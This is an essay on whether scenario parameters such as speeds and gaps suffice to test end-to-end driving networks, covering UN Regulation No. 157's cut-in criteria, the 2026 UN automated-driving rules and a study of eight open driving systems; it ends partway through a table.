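# Do Scenario Parameters Capture What End-to-End Driving Networks Respond To?

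## Logical scenarios and end-to-end driving networks

Before releasing an automated vehicle, developers need evidence that it can handle traffic without constant human correction. Much of that evidence comes from scenario-based testing. Engineers describe a traffic situation, such as another car pulling into the lane ahead, and test the vehicle or its software on many versions of it in a simulator, on a proving ground or on public roads. The versions usually differ in a few measurable properties: speeds, distances, accelerations, road shape and types of road user.

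Some driving software now consists of an end-to-end network, a learned model trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or into steering and speed. Such a network receives data such as camera images, not the quantities that the test varies. In those images, the distance to the other car appears together with the light, the weather, the colour of the paint and whatever stands beside the road. A test that varies distances is enough if the network's output depends on little else, but it covers only part of what can go wrong if the output also depends on the light or the background.

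### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, sorted scenarios into three levels of abstraction, and the field has largely kept their terms. A functional scenario describes the situation in words from an agreed vocabulary, so that experts can discuss it and look for hazards. For a cut-in it might read: the automated vehicle drives in the left lane of a straight two-lane motorway, and a slower car in the right lane moves into the left lane in front of it. A logical scenario translates those words into parameters and gives each parameter a range. It may add a probability distribution over a range, or a condition that ties parameters together, here that the other car must be the slower one. A concrete scenario picks a single value from every range. With illustrative numbers, the cut-in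 looks like this:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated vehicle | 60–130 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 40–120 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5–60 m | 25 m |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.3–1.8 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Lane width | 3.5–3.75 m | 3.5 m |

In the concrete version, the gap closes at 20 km/h, about 5.6 metres per second, so the cars collide after 4.5 seconds unless one of them changes speed or lane. Engineers can run only the concrete scenario, which becomes a test case once they add the behaviour they expect, such as the automated vehicle braking and avoiding a collision.

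ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, a chapter of the OpenSCENARIO standard, gives closely related definitions for a language in which engineers write scenarios that software can execute. (ASAM is an industry body that sets standards for vehicle development and testing.) A scenario is concrete when every parameter has a fixed value at every point in time. It becomes logical as soon as one value is open and a range takes its place, and the open dimensions together form the scenario space. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, put the same idea as a mapping:

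L: X → C

X is a set of points with n real coordinates, one for each parameter, and C is the set of all concrete scenarios. Each point in X sets the starting scene and the models that move the road users. The number n is finite, and the scenario's author has to name each parameter.

Testers adopted this scheme mainly because the alternative, driving many test kilometres, costs too much. Manufacturers had validated driver assistance that way, but Menzel and colleagues judged that it would not be economically acceptable at higher levels of automation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that crashes are so rare that a demonstration by distance alone would take millions or billions of miles. Scenarios let the tester go straight to the dangerous situations and repeat them. Ranges also turn a vague requirement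 ("keep a safe distance") into one that engineers can check. According to Neurohr and colleagues, one car manufacturer used this approach to write logical scenarios for a lane-keeping system from UN Regulation No. 157. A computer can draw thousands of concrete scenarios from such ranges in seconds.

### What the planner receives

Classical driving software is a modular stack in which separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes its result to the next, typically as bounding boxes and trajectories (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). In *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues define a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings and every road user in them, and treat it as the central interface between perception and planning.

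For the cut-in, the planner in such a stack receives an entry that amounts to "car, 25 m ahead, 80 km/h, moving left at 1 m/s". These are nearly the scenario's own variables, so an engineer can write the concrete scenario directly into the planner's input and leave the cameras out of the test. The full stack still depends on appearance, since glare can make the perception program miss the car. But that mistake appears at the interface as a missing or misplaced entry, and engineers can measure how often it happens separately from how the planner responds.

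Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that any information the bounding boxes leave out is lost to every later module. Ulbrich and colleagues had already observed that many implementations ignore measurements that fit none of their object models, even though those measurements may matter for safety.

An end-to-end system removes the fixed interface. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, apply the term to any stack whose mapping from driving inputs to driving outputs developers optimise, as a learned policy or differentiable system, for the final driving action or plan. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) gives the mapping in a compact form:

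planₜ = Π(Cₜ, Sₜ, Oₜ)

At time t the network Π takes a navigation condition C that indicates where the route leads, the vehicle's own state S (position and speed) and the sensor observation O, such as camera images. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), the navigation condition in recent models is either a target point in coordinates relative to the vehicle or a discrete command such as "turn left". The network therefore receives the automated vehicle's speed as a number, but it receives the gap, the other car's speed and its sideways motion only as patterns in the images.

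An end-to-end network can use cues that object positions leave out, which can be an advantage. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A network can learn to use the reflection, while a planner that works from object positions cannot. But a network can also learn to use any other pattern that happened to accompany the right action in its training data.

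End-to-end systems can now have structured components between camera and plan. Guan and colleagues describe systems such as UniAD, which organises components for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around planning. These components pass learned features to one another, so a tester cannot simply type "25 m, 80 km/h" into them as into an object list. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how testers see the problem, based on interviews with one practitioner at each of nine companies, a small sample drawn mostly from the researchers' own contacts. A chief engineer at a Chinese vehicle manufacturer said that explicit object-level models often suffice to represent rule-based systems, whereas learned systems increasingly depend on large amounts of sensor data. Two other interviewees named lighting and shadows among the effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce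 faithfully in simulation.

### The verdict as a function of two arguments

Let θ stand for the scenario parameters, listed in the left-hand column of the cut-in table, and φ for everything else that affects what the sensors record, such as light, weather, colour, texture, background or a dirty lens. Each test gives a verdict V(θ, φ), which is 1 if the vehicle fails and 0 if it passes. The parameters capture the system's behaviour if, for a given θ, V hardly changes with φ across the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to drive.

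The failure rate at one setting of the parameters is then an average over conditions, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs:

p(θ) = ∫ V(θ, φ) P(φ | θ) dφ

If V does not depend on φ at all, p(θ) is either 0 or 1, and a single run determines which. The standard for saying that V "hardly" depends on φ has to be stricter for a car than for most machines. A verdict that flips in one condition out of a hundred looks stable in a laboratory, but a fleet that meets cut-ins every day will soon encounter that condition.

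Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario as the integral of I(x) · Op(x) over all concrete scenarios x, where I(x) equals 1 if x causes a failure and Op(x) is the frequency with which x occurs on the road. This definition is sound as long as x contains everything that decides the outcome. If x contains only traffic parameters, I(x) has no definite value, because the network can pass the same x at noon and fail it at dusk. Replacing I(x) with p(θ), the probability of failure given traffic parameters θ, fixes the formula, but estimating p(θ) requires runs under many conditions.

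A constructed example shows the size of the possible error. Take the concrete cut-in from the table and suppose that the network fails it in 0.1% of runs under ordinary conditions, which make up 90% of driving. In the remaining 10%, perhaps low sun or a wet road that mirrors the sky, it fails in 9.1% of runs. The true failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 0.09% + 0.91% = 1%.

A tester who runs the cut-in only in ordinary conditions reports 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error. Varying the gap or the speeds more finely does not help either, because the fault does not depend on them.

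The omission also makes faults harder to find. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing in which one fault causes all the failures and engineers can remove it completely after seeing one failure. If each of t independent tests has a probability d of revealing the fault, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − d)ᵗ. In the cut-in example, 500 runs under conditions drawn as they occur on the road (d = 1%) have a 0.7% chance of missing the fault, compared with 61% for 500 runs in ordinary conditions (d = 0.1%). Real faults are rarely this simple, and a repair may be partial, but runs in ordinary conditions would still be more likely to miss them.

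If the tester adds a parameter with two values, ordinary and adverse, they can measure the failure rate under each condition and combine the two into the correct overall failure rate. To weight them, the tester must know how often each condition occurs. A tester who believes that adverse conditions make up 5% of driving instead of 10% calculates an overall failure rate of 0.55%.

### Open-loop, closed-loop and paired tests

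How much φ appears to matter depends on the kind of test. In an open-loop test, the network plans a path for a recorded scene, and the tester compares the plan with the recording, often by measuring its distance from the human driver's path. The plan has no effect on what the network sees next. In a closed-loop test, a simulator or a real vehicle executes the plan, so the plan affects the next image the network sees.

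The difference matters because a network's errors affect its later inputs. A network that brakes slightly late in the cut-in is closer to the other car half a second later, in a position that careful human drivers rarely reached in the training data. Tampuu and colleagues call this the distribution shift problem. A small effect of lighting on one plan can therefore grow into a crash, or the network can correct it at the next step, and an open-loop score does not show which would happen. In a closed-loop test, the scenario parameters set only how the cut-in starts, and after that the gap depends on the network's driving.

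Some benchmarks lie between these extremes. The first version of NAVSIM queries the network once on a real recorded frame and simulates the resulting four-second path while the surrounding traffic follows its recorded movements. The network therefore never receives sensor input that reflects its plan. Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, updates the sensor input after every planning step.

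A paired test consists of two runs that differ in one factor. The tester holds θ fixed, changes φ from φ₁ to φ₂ (clear sky to fog, for example) and compares V(θ, φ₁) with V(θ, φ₂). If the verdict changes, the changed factor is the natural explanation, as long as repeating an unchanged run gives the same verdict. A system tester told Song and colleagues that some critical failures occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions, so a careful paired test repeats the unchanged run to measure this variation. Paired tests also don't measure how often a condition occurs. In the constructed example, they would reveal that low sun is dangerous, but the tester would still need the 10% to calculate the true rate.

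### Three ways in which parameters fall short

The simplest shortfall is a missing parameter that anyone could have named. For example, a tester who thinks of low sun behind the other car can add the sun's height to the table and vary it. The route signal is a less obvious case. CARLA specifies a route as sparse points. Software then fills in points about a metre apart and gives the network one of them as its current target. Experiments in *LEAD* (2025) showed that planning broke down entirely when the target was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the vehicle in a roundabout. No traffic parameter describes the target's position, but it is a pair of coordinates and would be easy to add to a logical scenario.

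A scenario can also include the right parameter and still mislead, because the network's response to that parameter is irregular. Testers cannot run every value in a range. Menzel and colleagues mention a proposal to choose representative values by equivalence classes and boundary-value analysis, methods that assume neighbouring values mostly produce similar behaviour. If the network fails the cut-in only at gaps between 22 and 23 metres, tests at 20, 25 and 30 metres will all miss the failure. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) documents a similarly abrupt change in a planner that works from object data rather than images. The experiment placed the vehicle before an obstacle, with oncoming traffic that ruled out overtaking, and rotated the vehicle in steps. In all four scenarios, the predicted speed rose abruptly to the level of regular driving at a rotation of around 10 to 15 degrees. Finer sampling can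 find such a jump but requires more runs. The experiment also shows that irregular responses can occur without camera input, and along a parameter as ordinary as the vehicle's angle.

The hardest case is a learned association that nobody would have listed. Machine-learning researchers call it a shortcut when a network relies on a cue that accompanied the right action in training instead of the cause of that action. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robot control, adds that the correlation is easier to learn than the intended rule, and that the policy fails once conditions shift and the correlation no longer holds. Driving data can encourage such shortcuts. Tampuu and colleagues note that common behaviour, such as driving straight at a steady speed, dominates the recordings, and that high-dimensional sensor inputs contain many spurious correlations.

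If most cut-ins in the training recordings happened near motorway exits, a network could learn to slow down at exit signs. It would then look cautious in every test near an exit but react late on an open stretch. No logical scenario for a cut-in has a parameter for exit signs, and a tester who did not already suspect the association would have no reason to add one. This shortfall overlaps with the others. *PlanT 2.0* also explains the jump in speed as a shortcut, because the planner had learned to use its own rotation as a predictor.

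An experiment at Bosch tested how well a planner can score without seeing the current traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera input of DrivoR, an end-to-end planner, with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. The planner also received the vehicle's current speed, acceleration and route command. It could therefore use the road layout and the usual traffic at that spot, but it could not see the cars actually present. On the first version of NAVSIM it scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with its cameras and 72.9 for DrivoR with neither cameras nor memories. In most cases where it stopped correctly at a red light or crosswalk, the vehicle was already braking when the test began, so the planner only had to continue braking.

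On Bench2Drive the same substitution led to a much larger drop. Löwens and colleagues attribute this to the closed loop, the more demanding scenarios, the longer routes and an uninformative starting state. Their result concerns what a planner needs to score well on a benchmark, and it does not establish that DrivoR ignores traffic when its cameras work. Their tests on geographically separate data also did not support the suspicion that camera-based planners had overfitted to locations. The finding is still a problem for scenario testing, because it shows that a planner can score well on a respected benchmark without any access to the current position and speed of other road users, which are the quantities a logical scenario varies.

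### Whether the list can be completed

A defender of logical scenarios can answer that none of this counts against the definition, because any quantity can be a parameter. A tester who discovers that some part of φ matters can move it into θ. Menzel and colleagues kept their example short to save space and said that many more parameters would be necessary in reality; a truck could also have dimensions, a weight and an engine power. Their vocabulary for a motorway system includes weather, and Ulbrich and colleagues count light and weather as part of the scenery. ASAM's sample logical scenario lets the colour of a car vary between red and green.

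This answer is correct, so the dispute is now about which parameters testers actually use and whether they can ever know that the list is complete. ASAM asks that a concrete scenario fix all variables that may influence how the system behaves. For a planner that takes an object list as input, engineers can identify most of those variables from the interface. For an end-to-end network, they would have to know in advance what the network responds to, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

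A tester could in principle use pixel values as the scenario parameters. One full-HD colour frame has about 6.2 million values, and a scenario with a range for each would be complete for that frame. It would also be useless, because nearly all combinations are noise and no single range corresponds to anything meaningful in traffic. Useful parameter lists are short, since with ten values per parameter, the five cut-in parameters already give 100,000 concrete scenarios, and each further parameter multiplies that number by ten.

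Practitioners already face large parameter spaces before they include appearance. Those consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing research, pointed out that even simple cases need many dimensions, and the review found it unclear which dimensions existing studies consider. The engineers Song and colleagues interviewed keep adding road data and generated cases to their scenario collections, but none reported an established method for telling when coverage is sufficient.

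## The cut-in test in UN Regulation No. 157

The cut-in is also a legal test. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle in its lane for long periods without driver input. A driver may activate such a system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. One clause gives a formula that determines which cut-in collisions an approved vehicle must avoid.

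### Three scenarios and their parameters

Besides the cut-in, an annex to the regulation describes two other critical motorway scenarios. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane and may expose a stopped vehicle beyond it. In a deceleration scenario, the vehicle ahead brakes hard. These are the main parameters:

| Scenario | Starting speeds | Starting distances | Motion of the other vehicle |
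|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | Automated vehicle, merging vehicle | Lengthwise and sideways gap between them | Sideways speed |
| Cut-out | Automated vehicle, vehicle ahead, vehicle beyond it | Gap to the vehicle ahead, gap from there to the next, sideways offset of those two | Sideways speed of the departing vehicle |
| Deceleration | Automated vehicle, vehicle ahead | Gap between them | Maximum deceleration and how fast it builds up |

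The annex also lists vehicle dimensions, the number and width of lanes, gradient, road surface, lane markings, weather, and the amount and direction of light, so it does include factors that affect appearance. But it gives no ranges for light or weather, describes both as parameters that testers can add to suit the operating environment, and leaves them out of every calculation that determines which collisions count.

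### The time-to-collision condition

Time to collision (TTC) is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it shrinks. The regulation requires the system to avoid a collision with a merging vehicle if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. Testers take the TTC at the moment when the merging vehicle's nearest front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. Two provisos apply. The merging vehicle must hold a constant speed lower than that of the automated vehicle, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

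The formula follows from the braking distance. A vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to lose a closing speed of v. Starting to brake 0.35 seconds after the reference moment adds another 0.35v. Dividing the sum by v gives the right-hand side. For a closing speed of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the threshold is 1.39 + 0.35 = 1.74 seconds, or 29 metres.

| Closing speed | TTC threshold | Gap at the threshold |
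|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29.0 m |
| 90 km/h | 2.43 s | 60.8 m |

The concrete cut-in described earlier, with a 25-metre gap and a TTC of 4.5 seconds, lies far inside the region where the vehicle must avoid a crash.

The formula doesn't include the merging vehicle's appearance. "Visible" in the proviso refers to how long the movement has been in view, so a white van against a bright sky is treated the same as a dark one. At the threshold, the automated vehicle has about 1.07 seconds (0.72 + 0.35) from the first visible movement to the latest moment at which it can start full braking and still avoid a collision. If low sun makes it brake half a second later than that, at a closing speed of 60 km/h, it hits the other car at a relative speed of 36 km/h. (The square of the impact speed is 2 × 6 × v × the extra delay, where v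 is the closing speed, which gives 100 m²/s² here.) The speeds and distances at the start of the cut-in are the same as in a run that ends without contact.

### A careful driver as the dividing line

In the regulation, the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions comes from simulating a "competent and careful human driver". If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the scenario counts as preventable. The annex offers two driver models as guidance. According to the annex, an automated system might avoid some crashes that the simulated driver could not.

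One of them, which might be called the reaction model, can only brake. For a cut-in it works through a fixed sequence:

1. The other car's centre moves more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, which is more than ordinary wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s².

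The model classifies the cut-in as dangerous only when the TTC is below 2 seconds. In the 25-metre example, the TTC would fall to 2 seconds when the gap had shrunk to about 11 metres.

The other model brakes in anticipation of a conflict. It first checks whether the merging car would reach the automated vehicle's path before the automated vehicle had passed it. If so, it compares the gap with distances calculated from both speeds, a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s². With the automated vehicle at 100 km/h and the merging car at 80 km/h, it starts to brake gently at gaps below about 86 metres and reaches 4 m/s² at 52 metres. Braking stays at that level until the gap falls to 8 metres, then rises to 6 m/s² at 6.7 metres. In the example, this model would therefore brake comfortably at once, well before the reaction model detected any danger.

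Both driver models have a perception stage, but it consists of a geometric trigger and, in the reaction model, a fixed time, so neither driver ever fails to see the car cutting in. This is a sensible way to set a legal standard, since a regulator has to decide what a careful driver could have done with a given gap. However, it describes the vehicle under test poorly if that vehicle's perception varies with the light.

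Approval authorities use the resulting regions to choose track tests. Under the reaction model, a cut-in is "difficult" if braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a crash, and "unavoidable" if braking at 7.6 m/s² would not prevent one either. Authorities must test in both regions where they exist, but not every scenario has both. In the annex's data sheets, which cover speeds up to 60 km/h, a driver following at a distance of two seconds can avoid every simulated crash in the cut-out and deceleration scenarios. In the unavoidable region the vehicle may crash, but the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

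### The separate rules on sensing

The regulation addresses appearance in a different chapter and with different evidence. The manufacturer has to declare how far ahead the sensors reliably recognise a target. The minimum is 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. These figures assume braking at 5 m/s². Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 130 metres, so at the 150-metre minimum the system has roughly half a second to recognise a stationary obstacle and start braking.

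The sensors must also cover the neighbouring lanes. On the track, testers check the declared ranges with motorcycle and pedestrian targets placed at the edge of the lanes. They may also use objects that mimic vehicles with a weak radar signature, such as those with plastic or carbon-fibre bodies. The system needs strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the detection range, for example by slowing down in poor visibility or handing control back to the driver. A single perception error without a technical fault should not lead to a hazardous event.

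For most weather and light conditions, the evidence is documentation rather than a test. Track tests take place in conditions in which the system can be activated. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must satisfy the approval authority in an audit that the vehicle is safely controlled. The audit rules mention fog, rain, shadows and sunlight as possible causes of hazards even when the system has no faults. The regulation therefore covers both glare and cut-ins, but it does not require a test of a difficult cut-in in glare. An authority may add one.

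This separation fits a modular stack, where the detection range is a property of the perception program and doesn't depend on what the planner does with the result. Other audit requirements fit the same design. The manufacturer must provide an outline that includes object detection and decision-making. It must also list all input and sensed variables, with their working ranges and a description of how each affects the system's behaviour. An engineer can do that for the gap and speed of a tracked car, but not in any useful way for the pixels that an end-to-end network receives. The United Nations' title for the scenario annex limits it to "traffic disturbance", while ISO 34502, a separate standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, also covers perception disturbances.

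### From a few tested points to a whole range

The pass criteria in the regulation apply to any combination of parameters in which the system is designed to work, but a test campaign runs only some of them. PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation that ran from 2016 to 2019, developed a procedure for selecting and running the tests. Engineers store logical scenarios in a database and, where possible, take the parameter distributions from recordings of real traffic. They derive concrete scenarios from these, run them in simulation and repeat selected cases on a proving ground. Drives on public roads help to reveal situations missing from the database.

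To get concrete scenarios, testers can discretize every range, that is, replace it with a list of values. Take the cut-in ranges given earlier, with steps of 10 km/h for both speeds, 5 metres for the gap and 0.3 m/s for the sideways speed, and two lane widths. The other car has to be slower, which leaves 44 pairs of speeds and

44 × 12 × 6 × 2 = 6,336 concrete scenarios.

Halving every step except the one for lane width raises this to 82,984. A grid like this covers the ranges evenly but doesn't show how often each case occurs.

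Alternatively, testers can draw scenarios at random from the traffic distribution. The share of failures then estimates the failure rate on the road, but most runs are harmless. If one in a thousand cut-ins is severe, 10,000 random draws contain about ten severe ones. With importance sampling, testers instead draw severe cases half the time and correct for this by giving each severe run a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The same number of runs then includes about 5,000 severe ones, provided that testers know which parameter values are severe. If a network's failures depend on the background, testers will oversample the wrong cases.

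Whichever way they choose the points, testers who draw conclusions about the values in between need a smoothness assumption: small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the result. For a vehicle that brakes exactly as the regulation's formula supposes, this can be proved. Let m be the distance left when the two speeds match. Then

m = d − 0.35v − v²/12

where d is the gap at the reference moment. One metre less gap always costs one metre of m. Suppose the vehicle passes at a closing speed of 60 km/h and a gap of 40 metres. It has 11 metres to spare, and it will therefore also pass at every gap down to 29 metres. It will pass at every lower closing speed too. One run settles a whole region.

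### What each kind of planner has to show

Both assumptions, timely detection and smooth response, have some support when the planner receives an object list. Engineers can add the perception program's measured delay to the 0.35 seconds and treat missed cars as a separate failure rate. They can also read the braking rule in the code and find where it changes. In the anticipating driver model, for instance, braking rises, stays level and rises again as the gap shrinks, with no jump in the 25-metre example.

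Perception errors can depend on the traffic situation, as when a truck hides the merging car, so a single average delay can mislead. A learned planner that takes an object list as input is also not necessarily smooth, as the jump in PlanT 2.0's predicted speed showed. The case for smoothness is strong when engineers can inspect the planner's rule, but for a learned planner the evidence has to come from experiments.

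For an end-to-end network, both assumptions need to be tested by experiment. Detection is harder to test, because the network may have no detection output to time. Some networks produce bounding boxes, but a correct box does not show that the planned path depends on it. Testers can instead measure the delay between the first visible sideways movement and the start of braking. Repeating the same cut-in in different light, weather and surroundings, and with vehicles of different colours and shapes, would give a distribution of delays. At the legal threshold, the vehicle crashes in a test it must pass if any condition delays the start of 6 m/s² braking past 1.07 seconds, so the slowest few runs matter more than the average.

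To check smoothness, testers could use the grid results to predict pass or fail at random points between the grid values, then run those points. If none of 3,000 predictions is wrong, the rate of wrong predictions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence (the upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of runs). That bound holds only for the conditions of those runs, so testers would have to repeat the check in other light and weather. Experimenters have tested eight open driving systems to see whether real networks respond this regularly.

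### The 2026 rules for automated driving systems

The UN has since moved away from formulas of this kind. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, describes two votes on identical texts, one under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals and one under a 1998 agreement without that recognition, to which the United States, Canada and China belong.

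The reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date roughly one month away, while the secretary of the UN working party behind the proposal told AFP he expected January 2027. The later date matches the precedent of Regulation No. 157, which dates from 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021. On that timetable, the rules had been adopted but were not yet in force in autumn 2026. Regulation No. 157 remains relevant for lane keeping. A proposed amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), would exempt vehicles whose lane keeping system already has approval under the new regulation.

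According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts of the new rules relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must support it with virtual, track and real-world tests, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and the test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. According to WAM, the system must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

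This leaves more room for evidence about appearance than a formula based on speeds and distances does. An auditor can ask why a manufacturer believes its network brakes for a pale van in low sun, and the manufacturer cannot answer by citing a TTC threshold. However, the auditor has to think of the question. Draft guidance for the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. A mild cut-in in low sun is ordinary traffic with no vehicle fault, so a manufacturer could class it as nominal and test it only at noon.

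## Eight open driving systems tested for consistent responses

An approval authority that runs a few difficult cut-ins and infers from them how a system would handle the rest relies on the smoothness assumption behind the UN rules. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examined whether driving software justifies this inference. They varied only speeds and distances, the quantities that logical scenarios usually contain, in simulated traffic with one or two other vehicles.

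They looked for two properties. A system is rational if passing a test implies passing every easier test. It is determinate if passing a manoeuvre from one state implies passing it from every state the vehicle goes through along the way. If a system has both properties, a few hard tests can replace thousands of easier ones.

The study covers eight open systems. Four are modular. These are Apollo and Autoware, two widely used open-source stacks, and the autopilots built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. The other four are end-to-end networks. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes them in detail. MILE turns sensor input directly into acceleration and steering. Transfuser, InterFuser and LMDrive combine camera images with lidar (laser distance) scans and output a path, which a conventional controller follows.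 LMDrive uses a large language model to fuse the inputs, and InterFuser adds a rule-based module that adjusts the speed of the planned path.

### Lucky passes and the order of difficulty

A test is informative only if the result depends on how the vehicle drives. Suppose the automated vehicle is on a side road that merges into a main road, where another car approaches with right of way. The test counts as a collision if both vehicles are within d metres of the merge point at the same time. If neither changes speed, this happens only when

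|xₑ/vₑ − xₐ/vₐ| ≤ d/vₑ + d/vₐ

where xₑ and vₑ are the automated vehicle's distance to the merge point and its speed, and xₐ and vₐ are those of the other car. With equal speeds and d = 5 metres, the condition reduces to a difference of 10 metres or less between the two distances. A vehicle that ignores the other car altogether passes in all other cases. If a tester draws both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, such a vehicle passes 81% of the tests (0.9²).

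Making tests more extreme can produce the opposite error, because in some situations the tested car cannot avoid a crash. In one analysis that Li and colleagues cite, the other cars were responsible for 151 of the 192 crashes that a test generator produced.

To avoid both errors, Li and colleagues define difficulty through the set of safe control policies. A control policy here is the sequence of positions and speeds that the vehicle goes through during a test. For two tests with the same road and the same starting state of the vehicle, A is at least as hard as B if

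Safe(A) ⊆ Safe(B)

In other words, every way of driving that is safe in A is also safe in B. Moving the approaching car closer or speeding it up can only remove safe ways of driving, and the same is true of moving a car ahead closer or slowing it down. The order is partial and does not rank a test with a closer approaching car against one with less free road beyond the merge.

The hardest tests put the approaching car at the speed limit throughout and a stationary car beyond the merge point. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, calculated the smallest distances at which the vehicle can still merge safely under these conditions. In one case Apollo approaches at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and is 31.7 metres from the merge point, which is its stopping distance. If it accelerates, it gets there after about 2 seconds at roughly 17.4 m/s.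 Meanwhile the other car, driving at 80 km/h, covers 43.8 metres, and it needs another 59.5 metres to be able to stop. It must therefore start at least

43.8 + 59.5 = 103.3 metres

from the merge point. The stationary car must be at least 40.1 metres beyond it, since that is the distance Apollo needs to stop from 17.4 m/s. If Apollo were rational, a safe merge at exactly these two distances would guarantee a safe merge at all larger ones.

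### Failures on easier tests

The tests cover merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing an intersection with a yield sign and crossing one with traffic lights. For the modular systems, the testers tried distances from 0 to 320 metres for both other vehicles, first in 40-metre steps and then in finer steps wherever the outcome switched between waiting and proceeding. The published results for Apollo's merges alone list 1,001 runs.

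The table gives failures as a share of the runs in each scenario type. A transition failure means the system proceeds at the borderline, when it should still wait. A failure on an easier test means the system failed a test that was easier than one it had passed. A total failure means no combination of distances led to a correct result from a given starting state.

| System | Transition failures, lowest to highest scenario type | Safety failures on easier tests | Total failures |
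|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (modular) | 0.8–55.4% | Lane change 3.9% | None |
| Autoware (modular) | 16.7–61.2% | None | Lane change |
| CARLA (modular) | 9.0–47.5% | None | Lane change and traffic lights, from half the starting states |
| LGSVL (modular) | 10.5–58.1% | None | Traffic lights |
| InterFuser (end-to-end) | 5.1–65.5% | Merge 1.7%, lane change 3.8% | None |
| MILE (end-to-end) | 9.5–60.3% | Traffic lights 7.3% | Lane change |
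| Transfuser (end-to-end) | 6.8–71.5% | Merge 4.2% | Lane change, traffic lights |
| LMDrive (end-to-end) | 2.5% (merge only) | Merge 4.9% | Lane change, both intersections |

All eight systems had transition failures, and the end-to-end networks were not consistently worse than the modular systems. At intersections with yield signs, the modular systems failed in 47.5% to 61.2% of runs, and the three end-to-end networks that did not fail totally there failed in 60.3% to 71.5%. In merges, the end-to-end networks' failure rates stayed below 10%, while LGSVL's reached 31.5%.

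All four end-to-end networks failed some tests after passing harder ones, but Apollo was the only modular system to do so. Apollo also waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of its merge runs, although it had merged in harder ones. Li and colleagues conclude that five of the eight systems are not rational. The other three are not necessarily safer. LGSVL, for example, crashed or broke a rule at traffic lights from all four starting speeds. Its failures are easier to find, however, because they do not occur in tests that a tester would expect it to pass after seeing it pass harder ones.

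The testers added most points where the outcome changed, so borderline cases are heavily overrepresented and these percentages are not failure rates on the road. The two groups also differed in input as well as design. In the 2024 tests of the modular systems, the simulator supplied the positions and speeds of the other vehicles directly, whereas the end-to-end networks had to work from simulated sensor data. The end-to-end networks' irregular failures could therefore come from perception, planning or both.

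Apollo's results show that planning alone can be irregular. In the merge at 15 m/s, with the other car starting 80 metres away, Li and colleagues recorded these outcomes as they moved the stationary car farther away:

| Free road beyond the merge point | Apollo's behaviour |
|---|---|
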